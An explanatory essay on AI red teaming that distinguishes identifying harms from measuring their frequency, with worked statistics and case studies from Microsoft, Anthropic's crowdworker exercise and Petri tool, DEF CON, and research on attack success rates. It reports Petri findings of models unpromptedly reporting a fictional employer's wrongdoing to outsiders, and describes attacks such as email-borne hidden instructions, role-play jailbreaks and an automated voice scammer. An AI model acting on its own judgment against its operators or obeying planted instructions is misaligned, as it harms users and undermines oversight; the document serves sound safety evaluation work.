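# Identifying Harms and Measuring Them in AI Red Teaming

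## Finding a harm and measuring how often it occurs

In red teaming, people or software probe an AI system to make it behave in undesirable ways. *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* (Ray, 2024), an article on Microsoft's news site, traces the name to Cold War exercises at the US Defense Department, in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the Americans and their allies. Security specialists later borrowed the term for colleagues who attack their own company's systems to find weak points before attackers do. Red teams that test generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, look for break-ins and also for hate speech, sexual content and false information. They check for such content in ordinary use as well as under attack.

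Testers can ask whether a system is able to produce a harm and how often it does. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot that answers questions about medicines for a child's dose of a painkiller and gets an adult's dose. That conversation proves that the chatbot can state a wrong dose, however many other people get correct answers. It doesn't establish whether a wrong dose turns up in one conversation in ten or one in ten million.

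Identification is establishing that a system can produce a given kind of harm, and under what circumstances. Measurement is estimating how often, or how easily, a defined harm occurs in a defined population of uses or attacks. A rate needs both a rule for what counts as the harm and a set of uses or attacks to count it in. If the population is real uses of a system, the rate is called the harm's prevalence. If the population is attacks, testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge scores as achieved. The judge decides whether an output counts as harmful, and can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model. A mitigation is a change to a model or product meant to make a harm rarer or less severe, such as a filter on the replies.

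Prevalence and attack success rate (ASR) are both rates and are easy to confuse. A developer reported on Microsoft's community site that an automated red-teaming scan of a shopping assistant had an ASR of 0% when the assistant ran on gpt-4o-mini, 2% on llama3.1:8b and 12.5% on hermes3:3b. With hermes3:3b, one in eight of the scan's attacks worked. That doesn't mean one in eight shoppers receives a harmful answer, because most shoppers are presumably asking about products rather than attacking the assistant.

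### Debug testing and operational testing

Software engineers faced the same division long before chatbots existed. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, argued in *On the reliability of programs* that testing serves very well "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". His example was a machine at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and the machine could do about 2^14 a second, so trying them all would take some 30,000 years. Any feasible test covers a tiny fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra's 1972 Turing Award lecture, goes further and calls testing "hopelessly inadequate" for showing the absence of bugs.

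Dijkstra's remedy was to prove programs correct from their internal structure. Nobody can currently do that for a large language model, and no specification lists the right answer to every prompt. Dijkstra also noted that the multiplier in his example would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, and that from a "simple-minded point of view" only those need to be correct. This view is useful for someone who wants to know how often users will meet a failure, although Dijkstra rejected it because programmers reason about variables and have to trust the multiplier for any value.

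*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, in which the tester hunts for failures with inputs that seem likely to cause them, from operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the statistical distribution expected in use and waits for failures to appear. Debug testing may well find more bugs, but it does not give the tester a technically defensible estimate of how reliable the program is. Operational testing does, provided that the test inputs represent the way people will use the program.

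Their analysis relies on what they call a failure region, a set of failing inputs that one change to the program removes. Suppose a program has two of them. Normal use hits one region in one run out of 1,000 and the other in one run out of 10 million. A debugger who finds and repairs the rarer one has fixed a real bug, but the program still fails about once in every 1,000 runs. This is why, in some of the cases that Frankl and colleagues construct, the technique that is best at finding failures does not produce the most reliable program. In other cases debug testing produces the more reliable program, and they say there is no simple answer. The paper addressed a sharp practical dispute between followers of a development method called Cleanroom, who generally did no debug testing, and experienced developers of flight-control software, who found the idea of giving it up deeply disturbing.

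Red teaming is debug testing in this sense, and drawing a random sample of real conversations is operational testing. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini write that finding bugs is the obvious role of testing and evaluating reliability is a less obvious one. They add that the step from a finite series of test results to a belief about future reliability is often arbitrary.

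The analogy has two limits. First, Frankl and colleagues weigh a bug only by how often it makes the program fail, not by the consequences, although they note that one could repeat the analysis for each level of severity. Consequences are hard to ignore with medicine doses, where one tenfold overdose outweighs a great many spelling mistakes. Second, the program in their model always returns the same result for the same input, but generative models often do not. Microsoft's training page *What is AI red teaming?* warns that the same test prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. A single prompt therefore has its own failure rate, and one good answer does not show that the prompt is harmless.

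### Microsoft's guide and its division of labour

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* has a section headed "Differentiate between identification and measurement". In it, Microsoft asks whoever writes up a red-team exercise to make clear that red teaming exposes ways a product can go wrong and does not replace systematic measurement. Readers should not "interpret specific examples as a metric for the pervasiveness of" a harm.

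The guide has no date of first publication, but it existed by August 2023. Microsoft published a blog post about its AI Red Team that month and listed a guide that helps Azure OpenAI customers assemble a red team and define its scope and goals. Microsoft has revised the guide since then, because it now contains newer product names, so the current wording of the warning may not be original.

Microsoft tells red teamers to begin with open-ended probing and write down anything problematic. They start without a list of target harms because a list would narrow what they try. The team then uses their notes to draw up a list of harms with definitions and examples. In later rounds, the red teamers probe for the listed harms and add new ones as they find them. Systematic measurement comes after at least one manual round. This order makes sense because a team must identify a harm before counting it,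 and the list supplies a first draft of the definitions that counting needs.

The red teamers' notes cannot be used to measure how often a harm occurs. Microsoft's guide suggests keeping a shared spreadsheet so that red teamers can take ideas from each other's examples and avoid duplicate entries. This helps them find harms but distorts any count, because one person's success prompts others to try something similar, and a failure that happens constantly may fill only one row, the same as a failure that happened once.

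*Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* explains most clearly what Microsoft means by measuring. For each harm on the list, the team writes many varied inputs that are likely to produce it, feeds them to the system, and classifies the outputs against written definitions of what is harmful. This measures how frequent and how severe the harmful outputs are. Because the test set and the classification rule are fixed, the team can repeat the measurement after every change to the product. However, the inputs were written to provoke the harm, so the frequency is no closer to prevalence than an attack success rate is. A reader who sees a frequency in such a report needs to check which inputs it was measured on.

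Microsoft's own example of the sequence is Bing Chat, the GPT-4-based search assistant it released in early 2023. Specialists first red-teamed GPT-4. Then, according to Microsoft's post, dozens of security and responsible-AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing the search product before its release, and their findings informed both the systematic measurement of the risks and the mitigations. *Microsoft explains how its red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models*, an article in The Decoder, calls Bing Chat an odd showcase for extensive red teaming. After the launch, the chatbot sent some users abusive replies, and Microsoft limited the length of chats. Because Microsoft's post gives no rates, an outsider cannot tell whether the red teamers missed the problem or found it and underestimated how often it would occur.

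By 2024, different groups at the company were responsible for finding harms and measuring them. The company had founded its AI Red Team in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) draws on that team's work across the company. Ray reports that when the red team finds an issue, it passes the issue to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which evaluates how much of a threat it might be. Other groups then deal with it. A second article by Ray, *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* (2024), describes measurement work under the researcher Hanna Wallach. Her group also works on risks found through customer feedback rather than by the red team. It starts by defining the harm, which can be hard. Before it can count cases of a chatbot demeaning people with disabilities, for example, it has to define what demeaning them means. The group calls this step systematization.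 It then labels and scores responses from simulated and real interactions, and does so again after other teams have built a fix.

Ray sums up the company's approach as mapping, measuring and managing risks. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has functions with the same names. In the framework, mapping means working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there, measuring means assessing and tracking those risks, and managing means ranking them and acting on them. A fourth function, govern, covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three.

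The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Microsoft founded with other AI developers, also separates finding harms from measuring them. Its *FMF AI Red Teaming* (2023) defines red teaming as a structured process of probing "for the identification of harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". The results are meant to inform a separate "at-scale measurement of risks".

### The medicine chatbot in numbers

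Invented figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose the developer of the medicine chatbot hires red teamers, who try 2,000 prompts and log 40 replies with a wrong dose. The developer also has pharmacists read a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, and they find a wrong dose in 5.

Five bad conversations in 5,000 is 0.1%, which is an estimate of prevalence because the sample is random. Chance could have put a few more or a few fewer bad conversations into the sample, so the estimate needs a range. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. If someone drew many such samples and computed an interval from each by the same method, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true prevalence. The upper end of this interval is about seven times the lower end because the sample contained only five failures.

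The red teamers' 40 failures in 2,000 prompts are a rate of 2%, twenty times the rate the pharmacists found. Both results can be correct. Suppose the chatbot goes wrong only on questions about children's doses, where the right answer depends on body weight, and gets one in five of those wrong. The red teamers suspected this and wrote a tenth of their prompts about children's doses, but parents ask about them in only one real conversation in 200. The chatbot would then fail on 2% of the red teamers' prompts and in 0.1% of real conversations.

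| | Inputs about children's doses | Share of these that fail | Failures in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 20% | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Real conversations | 25 of 5,000 (0.5%) | 20% | 5 of 5,000 (0.1%) |

The chatbot behaves identically in both rows. Only the mix of questions differs, and the red teamers chose theirs. They would have logged about 200 failures, or 10%, if 1,000 of their prompts had been about children's doses, and none if they had never thought of children. The 2% therefore depends on both the chatbot and the team's decisions about where to look. It is accurate for those 2,000 prompts, but it is not a failure rate of the chatbot, because the prompts were not drawn from a population they could represent. Statisticians call the quantity that a sample is meant to estimate the estimand, and the red-team count has none. The units also differ, since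 a prompt is one message and a conversation may contain a dozen.

If the chatbot handles a million conversations a month, the estimate from the random sample is around 1,000 conversations with a wrong dose, with a plausible range of 300 to 2,300. Mistakenly using the 2% figure would give 20,000, about 20 times as many.

The 40 logged failures, on the other hand, are probably more useful than the 5 sampled ones for repairing the chatbot. Each comes with its prompt and reply, and reading all 40 together makes it fairly obvious that the problem is body weight, while five scattered conversations might not. If the developer's rule is that the product must never state a wrong dose for a child, the first failure is enough to show that the product breaks it, and no rate is needed. But the log can't be used to estimate how many patients are at risk. Rerunning the same 40 prompts after a repair also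 wouldn't show that this number has fallen, since it tests only those 40.

Prevalence in ordinary use can also exceed the red team's 2%, even though ordinary users aren't trying to break the chatbot. If the same chatbot were on the website of a children's hospital, perhaps one conversation in five would concern a child's dose, and prevalence would then be 4%.

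## What red-team exercises find, and why their counts are not rates

Red teams usually report their work as cases, each describing what a tester tried on a product and the particular failure that followed. Microsoft's AI Red Team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes five of them in detail. It uses the same headings for every case: the system under test, the actor the red team imitates, the actor's techniques, the weakness they exploit, and the impact, meaning the damage that could follow.

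In one case, a scammer emails hidden instructions to a user whose AI assistant summarises email. The assistant follows the instructions and shows the user a malicious link. The scammer is the actor, and hiding instructions in a document is the technique. The weakness is that language models have difficulty distinguishing their operator's instructions from the text they are processing. The impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data. The actor need not be hostile; in another case, the team played a distressed user to see how a chatbot responds to someone who talks about depression or self-harm. A reader of a case described under these four headings learns how to reproduce the failure and what to repair, but not how often it happens.

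Sometimes one instance of a problem is enough to justify a fix. In a video-processing product, the red team found an outdated software component that let an attacker reach internal resources with a specially made file. The developers didn't need a rate to decide to update the component and isolate it from the network. Harmful text and images are harder to assess. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a prompt has produced a harmful reply, the team may still not know how likely the prompt is to do it again, why it worked, or whether other people would call the reply harmful.

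They also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models. But it only measures harms that people thought of before writing the prompts, and new abilities can bring harms that nobody has defined yet.

Persuasion was one such ability. The team asked whether a leading language model could run a scam by itself. They wrote a prompt that assured the model nobody would be harmed and described persuasion tactics. Then they connected the model to speech recognition and speech synthesis programs so that it could talk with a victim. This establishes that someone could assemble an automated scammer from readily available parts, but not how many people would lose money to one. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no figures for how many people the system persuaded.

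Bullwinkel and colleagues' gender-bias case is closer to measurement. The team gave an image generator prompts that described people in everyday scenes without stating their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people's genders by hand. Because they repeated a fixed prompt and labelled every image, the share of images with a female secretary estimates how often the generator produces one for that prompt. If 40 of the 50 images had one (an invented figure), the 95% interval would run from about 66% to 90%. The team published four representative images and no shares, so the published case is still only an example. Even the shares would describe only the prompts the team chose because they might bring out bias.

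### A paid crowd and a public contest

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI developer Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to attack its language models. The models are long obsolete, but the paper documents the exercise unusually well. Anthropic asked workers to make an assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", but let them choose the topic and did not define "harmful". Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. At each turn, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to get a bad reply. At the end, they rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

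The workers produced 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. Anthropic then had three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations, and they often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

As a search, the exercise found a lot: offensive language, advice on violence, personal information (some of it invented by the model), subtle misinformation and a small cluster of attacks about animal abuse. But Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Anthropic's staff, probing informally, got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the released data contained no attacks of this kind.

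The DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas hosted a much more public exercise in August 2023. The organisers' initial figures, in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, show that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. Contestants had 50 minutes, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and chose from a board of 21 tasks of varying difficulty, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or making a model assert that an invented place exists. The three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Some contestants used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety training, and others imitated ordinary users. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) notes that the judges evaluated both groups on prompts that made the models misbehave.

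The judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions. The organisers give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but their totals give 42.3%, perhaps because they left out submissions that nobody had graded yet. Neither figure is a failure rate for the models, since contestants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded. The winner had 21 of 24 submissions accepted, which reflects both skill at attacking and good judgement about when to submit. The accepted submissions make up about 15% of all conversations, but that share depends on which tasks people picked. They had 2,350 conversations on the credit card task and 191 on a task about models overcorrecting for minority groups.

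Press coverage nevertheless drew general conclusions. ITPro Today reported that chatbots are "actually rather hard to trick" into breaking their rules but easy to lead into inaccuracies. It described the evidence as 2,702 submissions, but that figure counts only the accepted ones. Comparing how hard the two kinds of failure are to produce would also require data on the failed attempts at each.

The contest's qualitative findings are more useful. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' later report. The most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from normal prompting, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority about a subject. The organisers concluded that innocent users may do the same by accident and get the answer they want to hear instead of a correct one. Researchers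 could test this hypothesis on ordinary conversations. The pooled count is of little help in testing it, because the eight systems ranged from research models with little safety training to products with extra safety layers, and the data didn't identify the vendors.

### Search by software

Red teaming with paid workers is slow, so researchers started using language models as attackers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, passed them to a chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher model, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. They first asked the attacking model to continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions generated this way, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

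They then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, the same chatbot gave offensive replies to more than 40% of the questions. The attacking model had found a successful pattern, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this repetition as a general weakness of the method, because it limits the variety of the tests. A developer checking whether the chatbot had improved could get 3.7% or more than 40%, depending on how hard they chose to search.

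Newer tools hold whole conversations. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes one that the company released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario to try, called a seed instruction. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any software the target model can operate, and a judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. The auditor continues with approaches that look promising and drops those that aren't working. If the target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach.

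Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and warned that the overall scores are "rarely useful in absolute terms". Many scenarios don't try to provoke the behaviour a given score measures, so the average depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), with 181 seed instructions, repeats the warning and calls the frequency of relevant scenarios "largely arbitrary". Anthropic considers comparisons between models on the same seed instructions more informative.

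For the 2.0 release, Anthropic tried to make the scenarios more realistic by placing opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounding them with mundane material. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which lowered their scores even though the models hadn't changed. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers thought the likely reason was that some models had missed or ignored the less obvious opportunities.

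Petri's best result came from following a discovery with controlled tests. Anthropic noticed that models sometimes reported a fictional employer's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. The researchers read transcripts, picked out four factors that might matter, and varied them systematically. Models reported wrongdoing more often when they worked autonomously and when the organisation's leaders were implicated. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. The resulting rates come from invented companies and may not hold in real ones.

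Anthropic has since given Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, and connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for testing chosen behaviours in depth. In May 2026, Mitchell reported the handover in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

By 2026, agents could also run much of a red-team exercise. The operator states a goal in plain language, and the agent selects attacks, runs them and scores the results. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a case from the security firm Dreadnode in which one operator launched 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals and had an ASR of 85%. Kimi 2.5 served as both attacker and judge, so any error in how it identifies harm can affect both the attacks and their scores. Dreadnode used it because more heavily safety-trained models refused to write some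 of the attacks.

When an exercise produces several hundred findings, the scarce skill becomes deciding which are real risks in the team's own product and which are scorer errors. A dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for a measurement and, as Help Net Security warns, for security.

### From a search to a misleading percentage

Each step of a normal red-team search makes the resulting figure a worse estimate of how often harm occurs in use. This applies to the figures of 35%, 42%, 40% and 85% from these exercises, although all of them look like rates of harm.

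A search begins with varied attempts and then concentrates on whatever works. The jump from 3.7% to over 40% in Perez and colleagues' experiment came entirely from this concentration. Human testers search less mechanically, but a red teamer who finds that role play works will try more of it, and should. The share of successes rises as the search gets better at finding one weakness.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected, and some workers were far more effective than others. Anthropic also directed 17,739 attacks, 46% of the total, at a single model because it needed training data from that model. The overall 35% therefore heavily reflects one model and the habits of a few dozen people, and it would have been different if the same workers had been allocated differently.

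Red-team counts also include near-duplicates. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. Anthropic paid per set of conversations, so this was a sensible way to earn money. With 20 groups and 26 letters, one idea becomes 520 attempts, and the log gains up to 520 successes or failures depending on whether the idea works. Automated tools multiply results in a similar way. Petri's first comparison gave each model 2,775 scores from 111 scenarios, each run by five auditors and scored by five judges.

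Success also determines when testers stop. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of working, and each tester keeps trying until the first success. A tester who succeeds on the first try has a success rate of 100%, and one who needs 20 tries has a rate of 5%. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the average of these individual rates is −*p* ln *p* / (1 − *p*), which is about 26% for *p* = 0.1. Pooling every attempt by every tester would give about 10%, but only if testers log their failures and nobody gives up early. If they log only successes, the apparent rate is 100%. The two-reply design in Anthropic's exercise has a related effect. If each reply independently has a 10% chance of being harmful, a worker who sees two has a 19% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

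An analyst could correct some of this by merging duplicates, giving each tester equal weight and requiring complete logs, but the attempts would still not be a sample from a defined population. In a random sample of conversations, the analyst knows each conversation's chance of being selected. Nobody knows how likely a crowdworker was to think of a particular prompt, so the analyst can't generalize from the attempts to a larger set.

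The first half-million questions in Perez and colleagues' experiment are a partial exception because they came from a defined source, a particular model continuing a particular list. Apart from the classifier's errors, 3.7% is a fair estimate of how often the chatbot replies offensively to questions from that source, but not to questions from users, who ask different things.

### Whether thousands of attempts make up for it

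Anthropic's 38,961 attempts are enough to make chance error small. If they were a simple random sample, the margin of error around the 35% figure would be about half a percentage point. But that figure estimates how often these workers, with these incentives, considered themselves successful. More attempts of the same kind would narrow the margin without moving the figure any closer to the frequency of harm in ordinary use.

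Large logs are better evidence for comparisons, if the exercise was designed to allow them. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they were attacking. Every model therefore faced, on average, the same mix of skill, effort and templated attacks, so differences in success are evidence of differences between the models. The hardest system to attack generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that a separate model had ranked least harmful. A long prompt with examples of good behaviour made no discernible difference, although earlier tests on fixed prompts had suggested that it helped. These results held after Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for individual workers' ability.

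Even these comparisons depend on how the attacks are scored. Among the models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack according to an automatic harmlessness score, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained those models to maximise that same score, so I put more weight on the workers' ratings here, although they are noisy.

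Real red teamers pick the topics most likely to produce failures and the hardest questions within those topics. If we know what users ask about, we can multiply the failure rate on each topic by the topic's share of real traffic, but this corrects only for the choice of topics, not the choice of questions. It works in the invented example of the medicine chatbot because the chatbot gets one in five questions about children's doses wrong whoever asks.

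The DEF CON organisers suggest using their data as a benchmark. Replaying the same prompts on several models would give comparable rates for those prompts, such as how often each model refuses. This would work less well for longer conversations, because a contestant's later messages respond to what the original model said, and a new model may say something different.

### What makes a search for harms a good one

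A red-team exercise is better judged first by how many new kinds of harm it found. The 520 variations on one template add a single kind, and Anthropic's staff added another with a few role-play conversations. The follow-up contest at DEF CON moved in this direction, as its organisers wanted major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. Estimating how many kinds remain unfound is a separate statistical problem.

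Coverage matters too, because a search confined to one area reveals little about the others. Perez and colleagues measured how similar their test questions were to each other and found that the methods that provoked offensive replies most often tended to produce the least varied questions. Of the 100 phrases in their generated questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in an older set of attacks by people. Using both people and software therefore tests a wider range of attacks. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining open-ended probing with a list of known attack types. Such a list would have exposed gaps like the absence of coding attacks from their data.

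It often takes an expert to judge how severe a finding is. Anthropic's researchers weren't sure that their crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a weapon or a drug would work. Microsoft's team brings in specialists for subjects such as medicine. Severity also depends on the user, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

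A finding about a generative model should be reproducible, so the tester should save the prompt, record the system's version and settings, and run the prompt repeatedly. "Harmful in 12 of 50 runs" is a legitimate measurement of that one prompt, and it helps the developer tell a stable weakness from a fluke. It shouldn't be averaged with results from other prompts that the testers selected because they produced harmful output.

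Finally, both red teaming and attacking a model take money and time. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on crowdworkers alone in 2022. Three years later, it reported using Petri to rebuild an evaluation in about 15 minutes, when the original had taken more than an afternoon. A finding should include the resources an attack requires, since Microsoft describes the aim of its red teaming as making attacks as expensive as possible. A failure that anyone can trigger with one sentence usually deserves attention before an equally severe one that takes a specialist a week.

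## What a harm rate is a rate of, and how a measurement is built

A harm rate needs a definition of the harm and a population to count it in. Both are easy to skip, because any set of prompts scored by a judge will yield a percentage. Political scientists face the same problem when they measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy, and recent work on AI evaluation borrows their method.

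### From an idea to a number

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "democracy". The systematized concept is the one meaning a researcher adopts, usually in an explicit definition. Indicators are procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results. Researchers work down through the levels, but they also go back up when they find, from odd scores, that an indicator is poor or a definition needs changing.

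On this account, a measurement is valid when researchers can meaningfully interpret its scores in terms of the systematized concept. Adcock and Collier treat that interpretation as a claim that evidence could refute, and they separate it from disputes about the concept itself. Two scholars may agree that an index correctly records which countries hold contested elections and still disagree about whether contested elections make a country a democracy, which rechecking the election records won't settle.

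*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to generative AI. Its running example is text that demeans social groups. A team measuring this might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list linguistic patterns that demean them, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The quantity to measure is the number of times these patterns occur in a system's outputs. The team chooses an instrument, such as trained annotators with written guidelines, only after defining that quantity.

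Separating the definition from the instrument makes faults easier to locate. If a disabled reader points out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", the definition needs work, and better annotators won't help. If a software bug leaves one pattern out of the total, the instrument is broken, though the definition may be fine. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often jump straight from a broad concept to an instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers who were given no precise definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalization about a group is a stereotype.

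Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply the four levels to red teaming in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, with jailbreaks as their main case. The table lists their terms beside the older ones, with invented entries for the medicine chatbot.

| Adcock and Collier | Chouldechova and colleagues | The medicine chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Background goal | "It mustn't give dangerous advice about doses" |
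| Systematized concept | Probabilistic threat model | A definition of a wrong dose, a distribution of requests, and the conditions under which people make them |
| Indicators | Attack protocol | 400 requests, a script that sends them, and a labelling rule for pharmacists |
| Scores | Attack success rate | 60 successes in 400 |

Three steps connect the rows. Systematization turns the goal into a threat model, operationalization turns the threat model into a protocol, and execution runs the protocol to produce the result. A mistake in systematization means the team has defined the wrong thing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a conceptual gap. Mistakes in the other two steps cause measurement error, meaning that the result doesn't accurately measure what the team defined.

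### What an attack success rate estimates

In computer security, a threat model describes which parts of a system an attacker can reach and what counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a probabilistic version with three parts, written *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*).

The success criterion *s* takes a response and the prompt that produced it, and returns 1 if the response is undesirable and 0 if it isn't. It stands for the correct verdict, which an expert might reach by applying a company's policy carefully. Testers usually can't consult *s*, so they use a judge, *J*, in its place. A criterion can be perfectly precise and still useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of counting a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

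*D* is a distribution of attack goals. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as help with a phishing website, and the distribution gives each goal a weight. In practice, testers have a finite list of prompts that ought to represent *D*.

*C* covers the conditions, including the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints. It specifies how many attempts the attacker gets, whether they can change the system's settings, and whether they developed the attack on this system or another one.

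If *L*(*P*) is the system's response to a prompt *P*, the estimand for a single response is

α = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn at random from *D*.

Chouldechova and colleagues call α the attack success probability. The attack success rate is an estimate of it from *n* test prompts:

ASR = (1/*n*) × the sum of *J*(*L*(*P*); *P*) over the *n* prompts.

The estimate replaces the success criterion with a judge, the distribution with a list, and a probability with an average over a finite number of cases. A larger test reduces only the error from averaging over a finite number of cases.

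The criterion affects the measured rate even when everyone roughly agrees on what the harm is. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, ran a competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents (models that can operate software) by hiding instructions in material the agents read. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3%. Without the concealment rule, the same transcripts would give at least as many successes and probably more. The 3% is also a share of attempts, whereas an ASR as used here is a share of goals.

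That second difference can be large because testers may try each goal repeatedly. One-shot success means that a single sampled response achieves the goal, while best-of-*K* success means that at least one of *K* responses does. If each response has an independent chance *p* of achieving the goal, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For example, if *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63%.

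A one-shot rate can't be converted into a best-of-*K* rate without knowing how success varies between goals. Suppose one-shot success is 15%. If every goal has a 15% chance on each try, ten tries per goal will achieve about 80% of the goals. If 15% of the goals always succeed and the others never do, ten tries per goal will still achieve only 15%.

Rates with the same name can also differ in other ways. If one attack template works on 40 of 100 goals and another works on 30 different ones, an attacker who can switch templates can achieve 70 goals, but one limited to a single template can achieve at most 40. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the term "Top-1" for both quantities. They also distinguish attacks scored on the prompts used to develop them from attacks scored on new prompts. Picking the best template and scoring it on the same prompts tends to make it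 look better than it is, because part of its lead is luck.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues explain comparison with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on standard care. These figures are true of the patients in the trial. Saying that the treatment would do better among patients in general is an inference from the trial to a population. Calling the treatment superior adds a value judgment, because someone might care about side effects or cost as well as survival.

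Now suppose the researchers had measured survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for standard care. Everyone who survives three years has also survived two, so the shorter period favors the new treatment, and no statistical test could make the comparison valid. Comparing one attack's best-of-*K* success with another attack's one-shot success favors the first attack in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that did this with *K* = 392.

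Two ASRs support a conclusion about safety if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that comparing their estimands is a meaningful way to answer the safety question. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR validly measures its estimand. Ordinary confidence intervals don't show whether either condition holds, because they describe only chance variation around whatever the test estimates.

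Comparisons between kinds of harm often lack coherence. A red team may report that a model is more vulnerable to requests for adult content than to requests for hate speech because the ASRs are 60% and 30% (invented figures). But nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two prompt sets, so one may be much harder than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both sets came from real requests to a deployed product, the comparison would coherently show which kind of harmful request the product complies with more often in use, though not which kind it is inherently more vulnerable to.

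Validity can fail before anyone launches an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another research team had written to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked how the paid subscription model of adult websites works, which a chatbot can explain without breaking any policy. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the ten asked only whether the model was able to do something forbidden, and didn't ask it to do so. A model that answered all ten would have an ASR of 100%, though only one answer would clearly violate the policy. The judge's errors can also distort a comparison, especially if they are more common on one system's replies than on another's.

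Running exactly the same test on every system is not enough for a fair comparison, and it is not always necessary. If a developer trains a new model on a benchmark's questions, the unchanged benchmark no longer compares that model fairly with the old one. A team measuring toxic speech in English and French in Canada needs one shared definition but a different procedure for each language.

### Prevalence, success under attack, and effort

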